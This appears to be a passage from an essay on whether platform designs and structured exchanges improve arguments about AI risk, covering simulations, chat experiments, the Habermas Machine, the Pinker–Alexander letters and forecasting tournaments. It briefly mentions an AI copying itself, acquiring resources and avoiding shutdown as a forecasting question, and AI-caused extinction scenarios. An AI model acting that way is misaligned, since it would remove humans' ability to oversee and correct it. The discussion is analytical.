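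None of these experiments shows whether people argued better. Piccardi's team, for example, counted replies and found no clear change, but didn't examine whether the replies addressed the other person's point. The software would also need retraining for arguments about AI risk. Someone who calls effective altruism a doomer cult is being hostile without mentioning either political party, and a model trained to spot partisan hostility might miss it.

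### Simulated platforms

Only a platform's owners can rebuild it completely, so some researchers build imitations in which language models act as the users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 simulated users with personalities based on an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow each other. They soon followed mostly users from their own party, a small elite received most of the attention, and users with more extreme politics had slightly more influence. The researchers then tested six changes to the platform, each stronger than a real company would probably accept.

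| Repair | What improved | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order for recommended posts | Attention was spread much more evenly | Extreme users gained more of an advantage |
| Showing widely reposted posts less | Attention was spread somewhat more evenly | Users still followed their own party |
| Showing more posts from the other party | Almost nothing | Users still engaged mostly with their own side |
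| Raising posts that show empathy and reasoning | Extreme users lost much of their advantage, and slightly more people followed opponents | Attention became more concentrated |
| Hiding repost and follower counts | Almost nothing | Users reposted and followed more, but along the same party lines |
| Hiding biographies | Almost nothing | Users still followed their own party |

Larooij and Törnberg suspect that the basic design causes the problem. People repost what provokes them, those reposts win the writer followers, and the followers then see more of the same. If so, reordering the feed doesn't address the cause. But the simulated users couldn't reply to each other, so the simulation couldn't test whether a change in format improves arguments. The results concern who gets an audience, which affects arguments only indirectly.

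Simulated users can also react far more strongly than people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to interest 13,835 simulated users in news. Without any changes, 1.1% of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows involved news. Adding two news posts to each feed of 40 raised this to 7.6%, and moving those two posts to the top raised it to 40.8%. Adding news had an effect in the same direction in a human experiment, but Li and colleagues had no human results to compare with the effect of moving it to the top. They recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, which seems right.

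### Chat without an audience

A private chat removes the followers Ben was trying to amuse when he joked about looms. For *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* (2023), Combs, Tierney and colleagues built a private chat app and paid Democrats and Republicans to use it. Each user discussed immigration or gun control with an anonymous member of the other party, while a comparison group wrote essays on the same prompts. Those who chatted became substantially less polarized than those who wrote essays, and the effect was larger where the conversations were more civil.

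So an argument between anonymous strangers over text doesn't have to go badly, which is good evidence that screens aren't the whole problem. This is compatible with Bevis and colleagues' finding that talking works better than typing, because typing to an opponent can still be better than not communicating at all.

The effect of having no audience is harder to determine. The study compared the chats with writing an essay alone, and nobody had the same chats in public. Participants were also paid to talk to one person about one subject, while people arguing on X can leave for another argument at any time. A researcher could separate these causes by randomly telling half the pairs that other people would read and rate their messages as they wrote them. If those pairs became ruder or stopped asking questions, the audience would be the cause.

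### Help with wording

Software can also suggest changes to a message before someone sends it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 Americans chat about gun control with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, one person got suggestions from GPT-3, a language model, for rewording their messages. The suggestions kept the content but might restate the other person's point first, acknowledge their feelings or make the message more polite. The writer could accept, edit or ignore them, and accepted about two thirds.

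The writers' partners rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opponents' right to their views, but nobody's opinion of gun control changed much. This is partly reassuring, because the model was meant to improve the conversation, and it would be alarming if such a tool changed people's politics without their noticing. But it also means that the more pleasant conversations either gave people no reasons to change their minds or gave them reasons they didn't act on.

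Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) went further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after a German philosopher who studied public debate, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It worked in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
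2. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's shared view, and predicted which one the members would like best.
3. The members ranked the drafts and criticized the winner.
4. The model revised it in light of the criticism, and the members voted again.

Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views on the questions also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on the team's measure of agreement. The model's revisions gave some weight to the minority's objections, so the groups weren't simply adopting the majority's view.

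A model mediating arguments about AI risk would be more useful if it were asked for the statement that divides the group most sharply, in wording both sides accept. Members could all agree that "AI may pose serious risks and deserves careful oversight" while disagreeing about every premise in Ana's chain, much as the AI 2027 team and its critics could both call a forecast "possible". AI companies also have an interest in this dispute, and someone who thinks nobody can verify an AI system's goals has good reason not to let an AI summarize their argument.

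### Pinker and Alexander

Public letters let writers write at whatever length they want, but still in front of an audience. The fullest recent example on AI risk is the exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026. They had been arguing for years. In 2022 both joined a long discussion of GPT-3, by e-mail and in essays. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker was struck more by the model's blunders and Alexander more by its abilities.

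On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's resignation, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In a second post, he accused Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI because they are male or lead unconventional lives.

Pinker (2026) refused six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they turn a complicated subject into two sides, reward clever insults and depend on who buys a ticket. He added that people who want to bet should bet on predictions that can come true or false. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but still called most doomer scenarios preposterous and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking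 a person.

Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (6 October 2026), is ruder than his posts. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing about AI was "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage and watch him squirm. However, he promised to answer Pinker's four arguments in order before attacking his honor at length.

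The first of these was about intelligence. Pinker thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander answered that his argument doesn't require such a strong claim about intelligence. He said GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, later models will be smarter still, and at some point they will pass people. He also argued that the abilities go together, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each.

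Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the best language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander says he predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Larger models did overcome them, and a model from OpenAI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. On this premise the evidence clearly favors Alexander, but it doesn't show that a superhuman system would want to harm anyone or could do so.

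On 23 November Pinker published an essay that takes 52 minutes to read, compared with about 8 for his first letter. Its first heading, "Really? Really?", repeats Alexander's taunt back to him. Pinker opens with the ending of AI 2027 in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points" and concern for the suffering of machines "depraved".

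### What the letters achieved

The exchange did badly on hostility. Pinker's first letter was gracious, but Alexander's answer was meant to wound, and Pinker's second piece was sharper than his first. Having more room evidently didn't make either man kinder. Both were still writing for their own readers, and Alexander's challenge had already attracted podcasters and debating societies eager to host a debate. Alexander's insult had a point if Pinker had dismissed people's fears by talking about their sex or lifestyle, but Alexander could have objected without imagining Pinker squirming.

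Understanding improved somewhat. Alexander quoted Pinker's first argument in full before answering it, which most people on X don't do, and his answer was about intelligence rather than Pinker's motives. But neither man described the other's view in words the other would accept. Pinker attributed a belief in "perfect omniscience" to his opponents, and Alexander said his argument didn't require it. Alexander treated Pinker as someone who keeps predicting that AI is about to stop improving, though Pinker's claim that minds are collections of separate abilities is compatible with AI passing people at one ability after another.

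Alexander and Pinker spent a lot of effort on a premise that is probably a crux for only one of them. Alexander would have little left to fear if he became convinced that AI can't surpass people in general, but Pinker would probably still expect no catastrophe if he became convinced that it can. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker four days after the essay, Shermer (2026) also raises the question of whether greater intelligence brings any desire for power. According to Robbins, Pinker thinks people are protected because AI depends on chips and electricity that people make, while Alexander expects people to hand over control.

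That last disagreement looks more promising. It matches the second premise in Ana's chain, and it is partly about human behavior, which both men know a great deal about. They could write down their predictions of what companies and governments will let AI systems do without supervision by 2030. Pinker himself had said that bets should be about predictions.

Robbins complains that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and can't tell what they are arguing about. In the satire, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They seem to agree less than this suggests, because Robbins also describes Alexander as wanting a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

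There is no sign that either man changed his mind about AI. Readers may have, but nobody surveyed them. A private exchange with Pinker seems to have had more effect on Richard Hanania, a political writer. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* reproduces their e-mails about AI risk and says that his conversations on the subject changed his views quite a bit. But Hanania already knew Pinker, and the other person he mentions consulting, the economist Robin Hanson, is also a sceptic. Hanania might have become less sceptical after friendly conversations with Alexander and Yudkowsky.

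### Forecasters who argued for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, designed an exchange to avoid most of these problems. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent several weeks in 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half of them were worried about this, and they were specialists in the subject. Most of the unworried half were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events.

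Participants read and discussed each other's arguments without being asked to win. They looked for cruxes in the form of questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The best questions were those whose answers would change people's forecasts the most.

At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

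A calculation with invented numbers shows how a question can matter to both sides and still close little of the gap. Suppose Ana, at 26%, thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will find such a system, and that this would raise her estimate to 35%. Her two possible future estimates have to average out to her present one, so if the testers find nothing, hers must fall to 20%:

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 20% = 26%

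Ben, whose estimate is 3%, thinks there is only a 10% chance of such a finding. It would raise his estimate to 10%, and its absence would lower his estimate to about 2.2%. The gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates is now 23 points. It would shrink to about 18 if the testers found nothing and grow to 25 if they found something, even though Ben's estimate would more than triple. If a bystander puts the chance of a finding at 25%, halfway between Ana's and Ben's figures, the expected gap is about 19.6 points. Ana and Ben have found a good question, but they will probably still disagree almost as much once it is answered.

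The project did narrow down what people disagreed about. The researchers found little evidence that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments. When the question covered the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. So a large part of the dispute was about how soon things could go wrong and how badly. The rest seemed to come from general outlooks on how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs, and few short-term questions can test those outlooks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own disagreement with the AI 2027 team in much the same way.

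Twenty-two people are too few to represent either camp, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. The study also had no comparison group that did the same reading without the discussion. But the result matches that of an earlier tournament by the same institute. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts spent months trying to persuade each other about several threats to humanity, and they too ended far apart on AI.

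*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute's follow-up on the tournament's short-term predictions, finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. However, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly. So the results so far are little help to a bystander choosing between the camps, and neither camp can cite them as a reason for the other to concede.

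Since 2025 the institute has also asked a large panel of experts for repeated forecasts about AI. These will show when opinions change, and perhaps which events change them. They won't show how argument affects those opinions, because the panel's members don't respond to each other.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

On X, someone who likes a post may mean that it is true, well argued, funny or on the right side. LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky where people have argued about AI risk since long before ChatGPT, has separated two of these meanings since 2022 by giving each new comment two scores. Readers use one to say whether they want more comments like it, and the other to say whether they agree. Only the first adds to the writer's reputation and helps decide how high the comment appears.

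Suppose 100 readers see a comment arguing that fears of superintelligence are overblown. All of them think it is well argued, but 80 disagree with it. If the forum has separate buttons for quality and agreement, everyone uses both as intended, and each vote counts for one point, the comment scores +100 for quality and −60 for agreement. The writer finds out that the forum disagrees but still wants to hear more. If there were only one button and people voted according to their opinion, the comment would score −60 and most readers would never see it. The writer would learn to keep quiet or to post somewhere friendlier.

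This addresses the problem of people learning from likes, since it stops rewarding writers merely for saying what their side believes. But it may not work as intended. People tend to find arguments better when they like the conclusion, so the 80 critics might honestly rate the comment as poor. LessWrong also gives more weight to the votes of established users, many of whom share an outlook on AI. And a score of −60 for agreement could still feel like a public rebuke.

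Nobody seems to have measured whether the second vote, for agreement, improves arguments. LessWrong tried it on some discussions and then added it to all new ones, so there are no new discussions without it for comparison. The site publishes both scores, so a researcher could check how often readers approve of comments they disagree with. But testing the vote's effect would require the site to remove the agreement button from a random half of new discussions for a few months. Researchers could then compare how often dissenters come back, how often people ask each other questions, and whether anyone concedes a point. The experiment would be cheap to run and would use real arguments about AI risk.

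### Civility, understanding and convergence

The experiments don't support the idea, common among people who want to improve online argument, that civility leads to understanding and understanding leads to agreement. GPT-3's suggestions made conversations about gun control more pleasant but didn't change opinions. The Habermas Machine brought opinions closer together, but its participants didn't have to show that they could explain an opponent's reasons. The forecasters engaged with each other's arguments for weeks, and their estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart. Alexander insulted Pinker but also gave him a serious answer about intelligence.

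Most of the experiments measured feelings or agreement, but there is also a good test of understanding. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested asking people to argue for their opponents' view and seeing whether those opponents can tell the result from an argument by someone who holds it. Combs's pairs could have taken this test, and so could Alexander and Pinker. If Ben could write a case for alarm that readers who worry about AI mistook for Ana's, he would have understood her, whether or not he had been polite or changed his mind.

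Convergence is the riskiest of the three goals. Ana and Ben could converge by averaging their estimates of 26% and 3%, but neither would have any reason to believe the resulting figure of about 15%. They would learn far more by discovering that they disagree only about early warnings, agreeing on what would count as one, and keeping their original estimates until they see whether one occurs.
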